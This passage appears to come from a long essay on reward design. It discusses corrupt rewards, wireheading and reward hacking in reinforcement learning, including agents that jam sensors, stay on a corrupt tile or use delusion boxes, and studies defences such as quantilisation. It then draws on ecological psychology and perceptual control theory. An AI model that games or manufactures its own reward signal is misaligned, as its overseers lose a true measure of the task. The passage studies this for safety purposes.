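This is unsurprising, since nothing connects the observed reward to the true reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward. They construct a set of worlds in which both agents have a worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

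The second agent fails because it eventually settles on the state it considers best. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state may be worth only 0.1, while the state that looked worst is worth 1. This can happen with only two corrupt states. The agent might still do well on average if it correctly considered such worlds unlikely, but if it is in one, further exploration will never reveal the mistake.

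### Asking from somewhere else

An ordinary learner gets feedback about the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor is unreliable. Everitt and colleagues describe decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can receive feedback about one state while it is in another. Such an agent would do better to ask someone in the kitchen about the shower's reward.

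Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and each has a true reward of 0 or 1. In both states, the agent receives the same report, that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report must be true, because if it were false, both states would be corrupt. An ordinary learner would receive the same two numbers, but each only in the state it describes. It could rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards, the one in which both numbers are wrong.

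More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a report it receives in a state known to be safe, or from reports it receives in more than $2q$ different states. With one corrupt state, reports from three different states are enough, because at least two are correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn every state's true reward in one of these ways, and can travel between all states, the evidence-using agent's average regret falls to zero. They think that careful human evaluations given back in the laboratory, or stories that describe many situations, could realistically supply such reports.

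They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot learns about $\theta$ from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies in which the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

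In one example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.51, two paperclips are worth 1.02 to the human, and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may conclude that $\theta$ is well above one half and make 90 more, worth 45.9. The human does better by making one of each if the robot then infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

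The robot can still misread the human. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot with two possible states. In one of them, it always sees the human choose the action that suggests the human wants to stay there. The human may prefer that state, or may prefer the other one while the robot's sensors misreport the action. Both explanations predict the same movements between the states. If the sensors are faulty but the robot considers that less likely, it stays in the wrong state forever.

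Comparing reports from different places works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives them. If a supervisor thinks a red block under blue paint counts as a blue block, and the designer disagrees, the robot will receive the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling such errors of judgement requires other assumptions. They also leave open what happens when the agent can't see its true state, so their result doesn't cover a robot with a painted lens.

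### An experiment with a corrupt tile

For agents that can't get feedback about a state from other states, Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation. The agent explores, picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under simplifying assumptions, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, a well-chosen threshold keeps average regret to about 0.06 per step.

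They tested this on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward from each action, and with a "softmax" version that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the average true reward, over 100 runs of a million steps.

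| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

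Q-learning and the quantilisers have similar observed rewards but very different true rewards. The quantilisers' true rewards also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.45, because a run can end on either a goal tile or the worthless corrupt tile. If runs were equally likely to end on each of these tiles, the average true reward would be 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goals are fairly close to these averages. With one goal and the higher thresholds, the results are far below 0.45, so most of those runs must have ended on the corrupt tile.

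The experiment supports randomising, but it doesn't test the proposal to compare reports, because none of these agents treated reward as evidence or received feedback from other tiles.

### Evidentialism about natural reward

In a May 2026 talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx applies the idea to humans and other animals. He asks what, if anything, in an animal corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. He argues that it would have to be simple enough for innate signals to provide, so that the animal can learn from it, and would also have to be what the animal is ultimately trying to achieve.

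Innate responses to food, sex and injury meet the first demand. But if they were also the goal, science and love would only be means of producing them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. Goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish fit the second demand better, but people seem to acquire them by learning, which already needs something to aim at.

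De Font-Reaulx's answer, evidentialism, is that the reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that the mind tries to obtain this value rather than the signal itself. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, food produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to estimate how valuable the food is. Other information can also change the estimate, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

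In the formal model, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of going from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. The agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o\mid s,a,s',\theta)$ and updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the reward signal equals the basic value.

Animals may not carry out Bayesian calculations, so de Font-Reaulx also considers temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists use to model the activity of dopamine. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the long-run value of each state. With step size $\alpha$ and discount factor $\gamma$, each new signal $o$ changes the estimate by

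$$\alpha\,\big[\,o+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big].$$

If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the error in brackets is positive and the value of the sound goes up. When the learner stores a separate estimate for each state, de Font-Reaulx says, the estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is unbiased:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o\mid s,a,s',\theta^*\,]=u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s'),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Suppose a food has a basic value of 1 and gives a signal of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The errors cancel out over many meals. But if basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, a cake worth 0.2 might give a signal of 1.5 every time. The learner's estimate then approaches 1.5, and eating more cake never corrects it.

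### Would such an agent manufacture reward?

De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because wireheading would only create misleading evidence about its goal. People can discount an optical illusion once they know its source, and he thinks the agent could discount a manufactured reward in the same way.

The chess program shows when this is right. Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained program also uses reward as evidence, but it jams the sensor because it mistakenly interprets every reading as if the sensor worked. If it knew that a jammed sensor reads 1 whatever the principal thinks, that reading would leave its probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing on purpose would be worth −1/3. The program would then need no constraint on its actions. Everitt and Hutter think such an agent would probably solve the problem, but they fear that designers will find it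 too hard to specify how each state distorts the signal.

The argument therefore depends on the agent knowing which signals are false. Without that knowledge, an agent that isn't trying to deceive itself may still stay in the shower, as the agent in the corrupt reward MDP did.

The argument also doesn't apply to a temporal-difference learner. Suppose pressing a button has no basic value but always gives a signal of 1. If the step size is 0.1 and nothing follows the press, the learner's estimate of the press's value rises from 0 to 0.90 after 22 presses. The learner makes the same updates whether its designer calls the signal a goal or evidence about a goal. To discount its signals, a learner needs some model of where they come from. The convergence result doesn't apply here, because it assumes an unbiased signal and the button's signal is biased. So de Font-Reaulx's two claims, that ordinary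 learning still converges and that the agent won't wirehead, depend on different conditions.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a safeguard that screens experiences without an explicit model of how the reward is distorted. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies by its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one task, the agent waters tomatoes and can reach a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. On this and six other tasks, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

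The method has to start with experience without reward hacking. For the four grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in versions without the loophole. In the tomato task, they also gave the program an undeluded model of the environment for scoring the copies. The results show that a learner can use good early evidence supplied by people to reject bad evidence later.

### What the hidden value is

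In Everitt and Hutter's model, the principal's judgement fixes the true utility function, and in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the human's preferences do. An animal has no principal to fix its true utility function. De Font-Reaulx instead defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He gives the example of Kurt, who pursues holiness, and argues that we can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. He treats whether anything makes Kurt's estimates accurate as a further question.

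This explains motivation, but it weakens the comparison with distance. An object is some distance away whatever the retina does, so a visual signal can be wrong about it. If nothing makes an estimate of basic value accurate, a sugar signal can't be misleading, and the condition for convergence refers to a true parameter $\theta^*$ that doesn't exist. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, comes closer to an answer by suggesting that evolution has plausibly tuned these signals to steer people towards what is really good for them. The signals could then be right or wrong, but this answer needs an independent account of what is good for people.

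The blog post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defines a person's values as whatever consistent valuation most compactly explains the reward signals their brain receives. If half a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is faulty, because that explains the picture better than a sudden change in the thing on screen. Similarly, the best explanation for a drug rush is interference with the reward signal. An earlier post, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, gives a milder case. Someone enjoys a dish, feels disgust on hearing that it is made of ant larvae, and then partly discounts the disgust as a built-in aversion to eating insects.

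A commenter on the later post objected that some people say they love the drug. The commenter also doubted that people who reject it have simply detected a faulty signal. Those people may call the signal unreliable because they already dislike the idea of themselves pursuing the drug.

The definition also has trouble with consistent errors in the reward signal. If sweet food has always produced strong reward signals, "this person values sweetness" may be a shorter explanation than "this person values health and has a faulty signal for sugar". The definition would then not count sugar as misleading. The post counts lasting changes in reward, such as those from age or pregnancy, as changes in values. A permanent implant that rewarded pressing a button might therefore count as giving its owner a new value.

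A robot's designer can avoid this problem by specifying that the signal is evidence about the principal's judgement. The robot still has to infer that judgement from its readings, which would be the same in a world and its mirror image. The values it learns therefore depend partly on which errors the designer has told it to expect.

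## The argument from ecological psychology

Psychologists faced a similar choice earlier, when deciding how to describe an animal's behaviour. They could list the stimuli that reach its senses and the muscles that contract, or they could name the things around it that its behaviour deals with. Several psychologists, including James Gibson, the founder of ecological psychology, preferred the second approach. If behaviour is about things in the world, such as levers, hawks and theatres, then perhaps a reward meant to produce that behaviour should be defined over those things too.

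### The man at the window

In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), Edwin Holt describes a man walking past his window, then corrects himself and says the man is walking to the theatre. Even that may be wrong. If the man is a journalist, the society column he has to write may be guiding his movements. Holt advises studying the movements further until one finds the object, situation or process of which they are a "constant function". He means that the behaviour varies regularly with this thing, as the fall of a stone depends on its distance from the centre of the earth.

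To identify what something moves toward or responds to, Holt asks whether removing a candidate would change the course of events. Strictly speaking, a river flows toward the next lower level of the ground rather than toward the sea, because it would follow the same course without the sea but not without the lower ground. A hen that sees a hawk clucks to her chicks. She stops if someone shoots the hawk or takes away the chicks, so she must be responding to a situation that includes both.

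Holt accepted that every twitch of a muscle has a cause in the nerves, but he complained that a list of these causes leaves out their organisation. A coral reef consists of ions, but a sea captain who thought of it that way would overlook what matters about it. Holt also thought that as nervous systems became more integrated, the immediate stimulus explained less and less of an animal's behaviour. Psychologists call this the recession of the stimulus. *Heft (2001): 2.2, Molar Behaviourism and the Recession of the Stimulus* (2025), a blog post on Holt's ideas, gives a further reason for taking the wider view. An observer who considers only the few seconds at the window has to invent a hidden mental goal to explain them, while one who follows the man to the theatre can point to something real.

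### Heider's two kinds of description

In *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939), Fritz Heider used Holt's question to compare the psychological theories of his day. According to the biographical memoir *James Jerome Gibson*, Heider introduced the terms "distal" and "proximal" stimulation. A distal description of behaviour refers to objects and events in the environment, while a proximal one refers to processes near the skin, such as stimuli, muscle contractions and limb movements.

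Heider begins with the problem that any movement fits countless descriptions. A particle that passes through three points in a row could be moving toward an object $M$, away from an object $N$, or at right angles toward some line. To find out which, Heider moves the particle to a new position. If it still heads for $M$, "toward $M$" was the right description. A similar test would be to move $M$ and see whether the particle follows.

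Heider's best example comes from B. F. Skinner, who studied rats pressing a lever. Skinner granted that a rat can press the lever in indefinitely many ways, yet the rate of pressing changed lawfully, as if all these movements were one response. He could also test whether a feature of a press mattered by checking whether presses with and without it contributed equally to the total. Heider points out that describing the presses by their common result, the lever going down, is purely distal, even though Skinner explained behaviour by stimuli and responses.

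Heider finds that Clark Hull's theory also relies on the environment to define its responses, though less obviously. Hull grouped the different routes an animal can take to a goal into one "family" because they all lead to the same goal reaction. Heider argues that two goal reactions count as the same because they happen in the same place. The rat's movements can't be what distinguishes them, since a rat eats the same way everywhere in a maze.

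But Heider thought a purely distal psychology was absurd, because it would mean perceiving without stimulation of the senses and acting without muscles. It also could not explain why an animal perceives one object on a given occasion and not another. He quotes a remark by the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka that raises a problem for Holt's test. If an experimenter has just removed the food, a rat will still run toward where the food was until it is close enough to notice. On that one run, removing the food does not change where the rat runs, so Holt's test would imply that the rat was never running toward food. The test needs many runs, so that the rat can find out what has changed. Likewise, if a visitor scatters the blue-block robot's blocks while it is turned away, what the robot does next depends on where it believes the blocks are.

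Harry Heft, a historian of ecological psychology, warns against reading Holt through Heider's distinction, which would reduce the recession of the stimulus to a shift of attention from the retinal image to the object that casts it. Heft considers this reading anachronistic and thinks Holt's idea covers far more of a person's surroundings, including whole situations. Holt does invite the narrower reading when he says that an organism behaves with regard to the distant object and not to its retinal image. But the society column supports Heft, because nobody has written it yet, so no light from it can reach the journalist's eye. A reward in Holt's spirit might therefore have to depend on a course of events in the world, and not only on the world's state at one step.

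### Judging objects and judging images

Egon Brunswik measured how closely perception follows objects in the world. When a person walks away, their image on an observer's retina shrinks, but they seem to shrink much less. Psychologists call this size constancy.

Suppose an 80 mm cube stands 2 metres away, and an observer has to choose a matching cube from a set 8 metres away. A cube of the same actual size measures $B=80$ mm. One that casts an image of the same size has to be four times as large, so $P=320$ mm. If the observer chooses a cube of size $r$, the constancy ratio is

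$$c=\frac{\log P-\log r}{\log P-\log B}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the observer matches the objects perfectly and 0 if the observer matches the images. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reports an experiment in which ten people judged cubes on the floor of an auditorium at several distances. The average ratio was 0.86 when they judged the cubes in an everyday way, and fell only to 0.39 when they tried to match the images, as a painter would. In the example, those ratios correspond to choosing cubes of about 97 mm and 186 mm, so people trying to match the image would still be far from the correct 320 mm.

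Brunswik worried that results from arranged cubes might not hold elsewhere, so he also had an assistant stop a student at various moments of her day. The student estimated the size of whatever she was looking at, and the assistant then measured it. In the 93 situations that Brunswik analysed, her estimates of actual size correlated at about 0.99 with the true sizes. She did much worse at judging image size, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.85.

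The correlation of 0.99 somewhat overstates her accuracy. The largest object she judged was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range even threefold or fourfold errors hardly lower the correlation. But for the 59 objects larger than 10 cm, it was still 0.95.

The survey also shows how well image size indicates actual size. The correlation between the two was 0.70 over all 93 situations, but only 0.14 for the 59 larger objects. Suppose a designer rewarded a robot for finding large objects and judged their size by their images. The designer might be fairly satisfied after testing this rule on everything from pins to buildings, then find it nearly useless for furniture.

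The student still based her estimates on the light that reached her eyes and whatever she already knew. Her success is evidence that a function of someone's history can track the world very closely under ordinary conditions, which a belief reward also requires.

### The lens model

Brunswik's explanation was that people combine many unreliable signs. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes his diagram of this process, which grew out of an earlier idea of Heider's. The distal variable, such as an object's distance, is on the left. Lines fan out from it to a column of proximal cues, then converge on the person's judgment on the right, like light passing through a lens.

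In the model, a cue's ecological validity is the strength of its relation to the distal variable, and its utilization is the strength of its relation to the judgment. Achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the truth. In a 1955 study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, ten clinical psychologists each judged the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The median achievement was 0.47.

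For distance, Brunswik gives some preliminary validities from photographs. An object's height in the picture had a validity of about 0.6, the number of things between two objects about 0.4, and brightness about 0.2. If these cues were uncorrelated with one another, the best weighted sum of them would have a correlation with distance of

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2+0.2^2}\approx0.75.$$

A person can also judge distance when one cue is missing, by relying on the others. The cues vary from one occasion to the next, but they are always cues to distance. This makes Heider's point about the lever more exact and applies it to perception instead of action.

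Brunswik did not think better processing could make such judgments "foolproof". He blamed errors partly on the organism but more on the environment, where the links between objects and cues are undependable. His work therefore supports defining a robot's task by the blocks, but it does not show that a machine can measure the blocks without error.

### Gibson's affordances

Gibson was Holt's student, according to *Reading Group* (2010), a blog post on Heft's history, and like Holt, he asked what in the environment an action relates to. His answer was often an affordance. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) quotes a definition of affordances as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A firm surface at knee height affords sitting, and a gap in a hedge affords passing through.

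So when ecological psychologists say that behaviour relates to the physical world, they mean objects, surfaces and places at the animal's own scale, not mass, wavelength or the positions of particles. Brunswik makes a similar point about the sizes in his survey. A room contains endlessly many measurable lengths, and he counted only the sizes of things the student attended to as things she might handle or move around. A world-based reward for the blue-block robot would likewise refer to blocks and a corner, and the designer would still have to choose those units.

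Affordances make the choice harder in one respect, because the same object can offer different actions to different actors. A surface that an adult can sit on may block a toddler's way. *Redefining Affordance* describes a split among Gibson's successors over whether affordances are properties of the environment or relations between an actor and the environment. If they are relations, a designer who wants to reward a robot for keeping a room walkable has to specify who will be walking in it, since a corridor that is clear enough for the robot may be too narrow for its owner.

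Gibson disagreed with Brunswik about how animals perceive these things. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, he held that people perceive objects directly, without inferring them from cues. He thought the light reaching a moving observer contains patterns that specify their source, meaning that in the animal's normal surroundings a given pattern occurs only when its source is present. In *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (1981), Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defend his claim that laws relate organisms to affordances.

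The horizon provides an example. On level ground, let an observer's eyes be at height $h$ and let a post of height $H$ stand at distance $d$. On a flat picture plane, the height of the post's image is proportional to $H/d$, and the stretch from its base to the horizon is proportional to $h/d$. The distance cancels:

$$\frac{H/d}{h/d}=\frac{H}{h}.$$

If the observer's eyes are 1.5 metres above the ground, the horizon cuts a 3-metre post in half, whether the post is 10 metres away or 100. The size of the image alone is a poor guide to the post's height, as Brunswik's figures would suggest, but the proportion of the post below the horizon determines its height relative to the observer's eye level.

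Where such patterns exist, the dispute over rewards matters much less. A rule that rewarded the ratio would also reward the height of the post, so one function could be both sensor-based and world-based. Gibson's followers might therefore reject the premise that successes cannot be defined in sensory terms. They could say that the definition lies in relations within the light and in how those relations change as the observer moves, whereas the designer had looked for it in single images.

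But the guarantee holds only while the surroundings are normal. The calculation for the post assumes that the post stands on level ground. Heider quotes Koffka's observation that a person would see a table if one could produce on their retinas the pattern that a table normally produces. A robot with a brush or a delusion box may be able to produce such a misleading pattern on its own sensors.

### From describing an act to rewarding it

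Applied to reward design, the argument would be that the best description of an agent's behaviour refers to distal things, so the reward meant to produce that behaviour should too. Nobody seems to have made this argument in print, and it is best treated as an inference from the psychology. Researchers who have brought affordances into reinforcement learning did so for other purposes. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, take the reward as given and use affordances to narrow down the actions an agent has to consider, which speeds up planning, and to help it learn a simpler model of what its actions do. *Redefining Affordance* also takes the reward as given, and its agent uses rewards to improve its estimates of what it can do.

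Skinner's lever offers the strongest support for the inference. If a designer could refer only to a rat's sensations and movements, a rule for rewarding presses would have to cover either paw, the nose, slow presses and fast ones, and would still miss any new way of pressing the rat found later. A switch under the lever detects them all. The blue-block robot presents the same difficulty. With 20 arrangements of the blocks in the corner, 50 camera positions and 10 levels of light, 10,000 different images can show the same success. All of them show the blocks in the corner, but a designer who has only the images has no obvious way to tell whether a new image does too.

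A long list of patterns could still serve as a sensory rule. A neural network trained on enough photographs might recognise nearly all 10,000 images, and its output would be a function of the image. Skinner's rats show only that many proximal patterns can go with one success. A correct sensory rule is impossible only if a single pattern can go with both success and failure. Turner's argument for that possibility doesn't depend on how anyone describes behaviour.

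Ecological psychology does give designers a reason to expect problems with a rule fitted to examples. If photographs belong to the class because of the blocks in them, a rule that relies on some other regularity may fail on new photographs, much as image size failed as a guide to the larger objects in the student's day.

Designers can also take the distal description too far by using it to organise the machine's internal workings. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a small robot that had to pick up cylinders and drop them outside a walled arena. Engineers usually divided such a job into behaviours like "approach" and "avoid", with a module for each. Nolfi argued that these words describe the robot from an observer's point of view, and that the division should follow the robot's own loops of sensing and moving.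 He compared five kinds of neural network. The best results came from one in which the use of the modules was itself evolved, and its modules did not correspond to any of the behaviours an observer would name.

This counts against using distal descriptions as a plan for the controller, but not against using them to define the task. Nolfi used them that way himself, since a trial could end early only when the robot had correctly released a cylinder. The inference from ecological psychology is plausible only for what counts as success, which is a separate question from how the robot achieves it.

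### Selection without distal terms

Heider himself raises the most serious objection. Psychologists who prefer proximal terms, he writes, nearly always explain the fit between behaviour and distant objects by selection. An organism could form endlessly many bonds between stimuli and responses, but contact with the environment strengthens only a few, and those that survive suit the objects around the organism. Heider compares this to Darwin's account of how useful traits arise. The selection process can be described without referring to the objects.

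Suppose the blue-block robot trains in a room without paint, and its reward is the fraction of its camera image that is blue. Training strengthens whatever behavior fills the image with blue, and in this room only gathering the blocks does that. An observer applies Heider's test and finds that the robot still goes to the blocks when they start somewhere else or when someone moves the chairs. "It is gathering the blocks" correctly describes what the robot does in this room, although its reward doesn't refer to blocks. The description therefore doesn't logically imply what the reward is defined over. Perceptual control theory takes a related view of people, holding that a fielder, for example, catches a ball by controlling something sensed.

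In Holt's example of a river, each bit of water responds only to the forces acting on it where it is, yet the whole river reaches lower ground. Heider thought the Gestalt psychologists had the best account of such cases, because in a gravitational field the local force and the eventual destination are two aspects of the same thing. A reinforcement learner's value estimates can play a role similar to that of the gravitational field. If they rise steadily toward a goal, an agent that compares only its next few options will still reach it.

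Heider also lists replies from opponents of selection. One is that the behaviour is too complex to have arisen by chance. If a robot moving at random had an independent 1% chance of leaving each block in the corner, it would gather all four about once in 100 million attempts, so there would be almost no successes to select. A reward that rises a little with each block avoids this problem. But such a reward can count either blue pixels or blocks, so the reply doesn't favour defining reward over observations or over the world. Another reply is that animals behave appropriately in situations where no selection has taken place. Defenders of selection answer that habits formed in many cases extend to new ones, though experiments are needed to show how far.

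His own criticism is sharper. He suspected that explanations by selection succeed only because someone has slipped distal terms into the assumptions, as Hull did when he identified goal reactions by their location. With a camera rule, the distal terms enter through the training setup. The program only counts pixels, as anyone can confirm by reading it, but the pixel count led to block-gathering because someone who was thinking about blocks took away the paint, scattered the blocks before each attempt and made sure that nothing else in view was blue.

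So even a designer who bases the robot's reward on pixels needs a distal description of the task to choose the rule, prepare the room and check the result. Preparing the room is the step most likely to fail in a workshop or a home, where the designer can't keep every pot of paint locked away.

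## When controlling a sensed quantity controls the world

A robot rewarded only for the number of blue pixels it sees will gather blue blocks if somebody has removed the blue paint. According to perceptual control theory, living things similarly affect the world by acting to keep what they sense at a preferred value. William Powers and his colleagues began publishing the theory in 1957, and his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, explains it in detail. If the theory is right, goals defined over the senses work well for people and animals, and a designer would want to know why.

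### The control loop

*You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) gives the example of a driver who wants to see the car a certain distance from the middle line. That desired distance is the reference, $r$, and the distance the driver sees is the perception, $p$. The error, $r-p$, drives an output, $o$, here a turn of the wheel, which changes the view. An outside influence that also changes the view, such as a gust of wind, is called a disturbance, $d$. The view causes the steering at the same time as the steering changes the view.

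An electric heater makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose the heater adds $o$ degrees to a room that would otherwise be at temperature $d$, and its output is $G$ times the error:

$$o=G(r-p),\qquad p=d+o,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{Gr+d}{1+G}.$$

If $G$ is large, $p$ stays close to $r$ whatever the weather does. Now suppose someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, which warms the sensor by 5 degrees and leaves the rest of the room alone. With $r=20$ °C and $G=49$, the results are:

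| Situation | Heater adds | Sensor reads | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unheated room would be 5 °C | 14.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Unheated room would be −5 °C | 24.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Unheated room would be 5 °C, lamp beside the sensor | 9.8 | 19.8 | 14.8 |

The heater almost completely cancels a 10-degree drop in outdoor temperature. It also cancels the lamp's effect on the reading, by letting the room go cold. A larger $G$ brings the reading closer to 20 but leaves the room near 15.

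This may not count against sensor-based objectives, because "perception" is a broad term in the theory. Marken's examples range from the loudness of a sound to the honesty of a sales pitch. A heater that compared five sensors and ignored any outlier would still be controlling a perception, and one lamp wouldn't throw off its reading. The blue-block robot's estimate of where the blocks are would also count as a perception. So the theory gives no reason to prefer rewarding the camera image over rewarding a belief about the room. It implies only that whatever the agent controls has to reach it through its inputs.

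### Finding out what a system controls

While the reading matches the room's temperature, an observer can't tell which of them the heater is controlling. An experimenter can find out using the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses a variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong. If it hardly changes because the system is acting to cancel the disturbance, the guess may be right.

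Marken imagines trying this test on a beaver, which may build its dam to keep the noise of flowing water at zero. The experimenter plays the sound of water through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, it may be controlling the noise. Nobody had done this test systematically when Marken wrote, though he cites observations that suggest beavers might behave this way. Burying the loudspeaker would stop the noise without making the dam leak any less.

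One disturbance is seldom enough to identify the variable a system controls. A thermostat's furnace cuts back when someone puts a heater near the sensor, but a device that controls humidity might do the same. The experimenter therefore has to keep testing until every disturbance that should affect the variable has failed to affect it.

The method looks for a lack of effect, whereas most experiments look for an effect. In an experiment by Powers, a person moves a handle to hold a cursor on a target while a computer pushes the cursor about. The handle movements correlate at about −0.99 with the computer's pushes, which the person can't see, and hardly at all with the cursor's position, which is all the person can see. The hand cancels nearly all of the computer's pushes, so the cursor's visible movements are only what remains. A psychologist who looked for the cause of the hand movements in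 what the person saw would therefore find almost nothing.

### Where to run for a fly ball

Catching a fly ball is the standard case of someone who gets a result in the world by controlling something sensed. Suppose the ball starts at the fielder's eye height with horizontal speed $v$ and comes back down to that height after a time $T$. Without air resistance, its height above eye level at time $t$ is $\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder who is standing where the ball will come down is a horizontal distance $v(T-t)$ from it. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle $\alpha$ is the height divided by this distance:

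$$\tan\alpha=\frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)}=\frac{g\,t}{2v}.$$

The time of flight cancels, and the tangent rises at the constant rate $g/2v$.

If the ball is going to come down a distance $s$ behind the fielder, the horizontal distance is $v(T-t)-s$ instead. Writing $c$ for $s/v$, the tangent becomes

$$\tan\alpha=\frac{g}{2v}\left[\,t-c+\frac{c\,(T-c)}{T-t-c}\,\right].$$

Only the last term is not a straight line in $t$. It curves upwards if $c$ is positive, until the ball passes overhead, and downwards if $c$ is negative, which means the ball will drop in front. For a ball that travels at 15 metres per second and stays up for 4 seconds, the tangents are:

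| Where the ball will come down | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fielder | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 6 m behind | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 6 m in front | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

So if the tangent is accelerating, the fielder should run back, and if it is slowing down, the fielder should run in. A fielder already running should adjust speed until the tangent rises steadily. This strategy, which Seville Chapman published in 1968, is called optical acceleration cancellation. It is a control loop whose reference is zero acceleration and whose output is running speed.

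When the ball comes back down to eye level, its height above the eye is zero. If the tangent has risen steadily until then, it is still positive, which is possible only if the horizontal distance has also shrunk to zero. The ball is therefore right in front of the fielder's face. This argument doesn't assume a parabola, so it also holds with air resistance, provided the fielder can run fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily.

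By the same reasoning, a fielder who moved so as to keep the ball at any fixed angle above the horizon would also meet it. A successful catch is therefore poor evidence about which quantity the fielder was controlling.

### Balls that break the laws of physics

McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed fielders catching balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The fielders ran so that the acceleration of the tangent of their gaze's angle of elevation stayed close to zero, and in 74% of catches they had started in the right direction within 840 milliseconds. This strategy would get them to the ball without their knowing where it would land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* calls this "prospective control", because the fielder responds to the ball's current motion and predicts nothing.

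The two main rival theories are that fielders run so that the ball's image traces a straight line, and that they use a mental model of how balls fly to predict the landing point. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths for ordinary balls.

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) in effect ran a test for the controlled variable, using virtual fly balls to find out whether fielders predict a ball's flight or cancel the acceleration of its image. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and chased the balls around a space 40 feet square (Brown University, 2010). Some of the balls followed physically impossible trajectories. A player relying on a model of normal flight should run to the wrong place for these balls, while one cancelling acceleration should respond to whatever the image did. The players' movements fitted the cancelling strategy.

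Very high pop-ups come close to doing the same thing outdoors. Air resistance steadily slows the horizontal motion of an ordinary fly ball. In a towering pop-up, according to *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008), the force from the ball's spin can speed that motion up again after the peak, and the path may even loop. Infielders then run one way and then back, especially if the ball is going to land near them. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite this work as evidence that fielders keep cancelling acceleration even on these pop-ups. If so, they start in the wrong direction because of the image's early motion and correct late.

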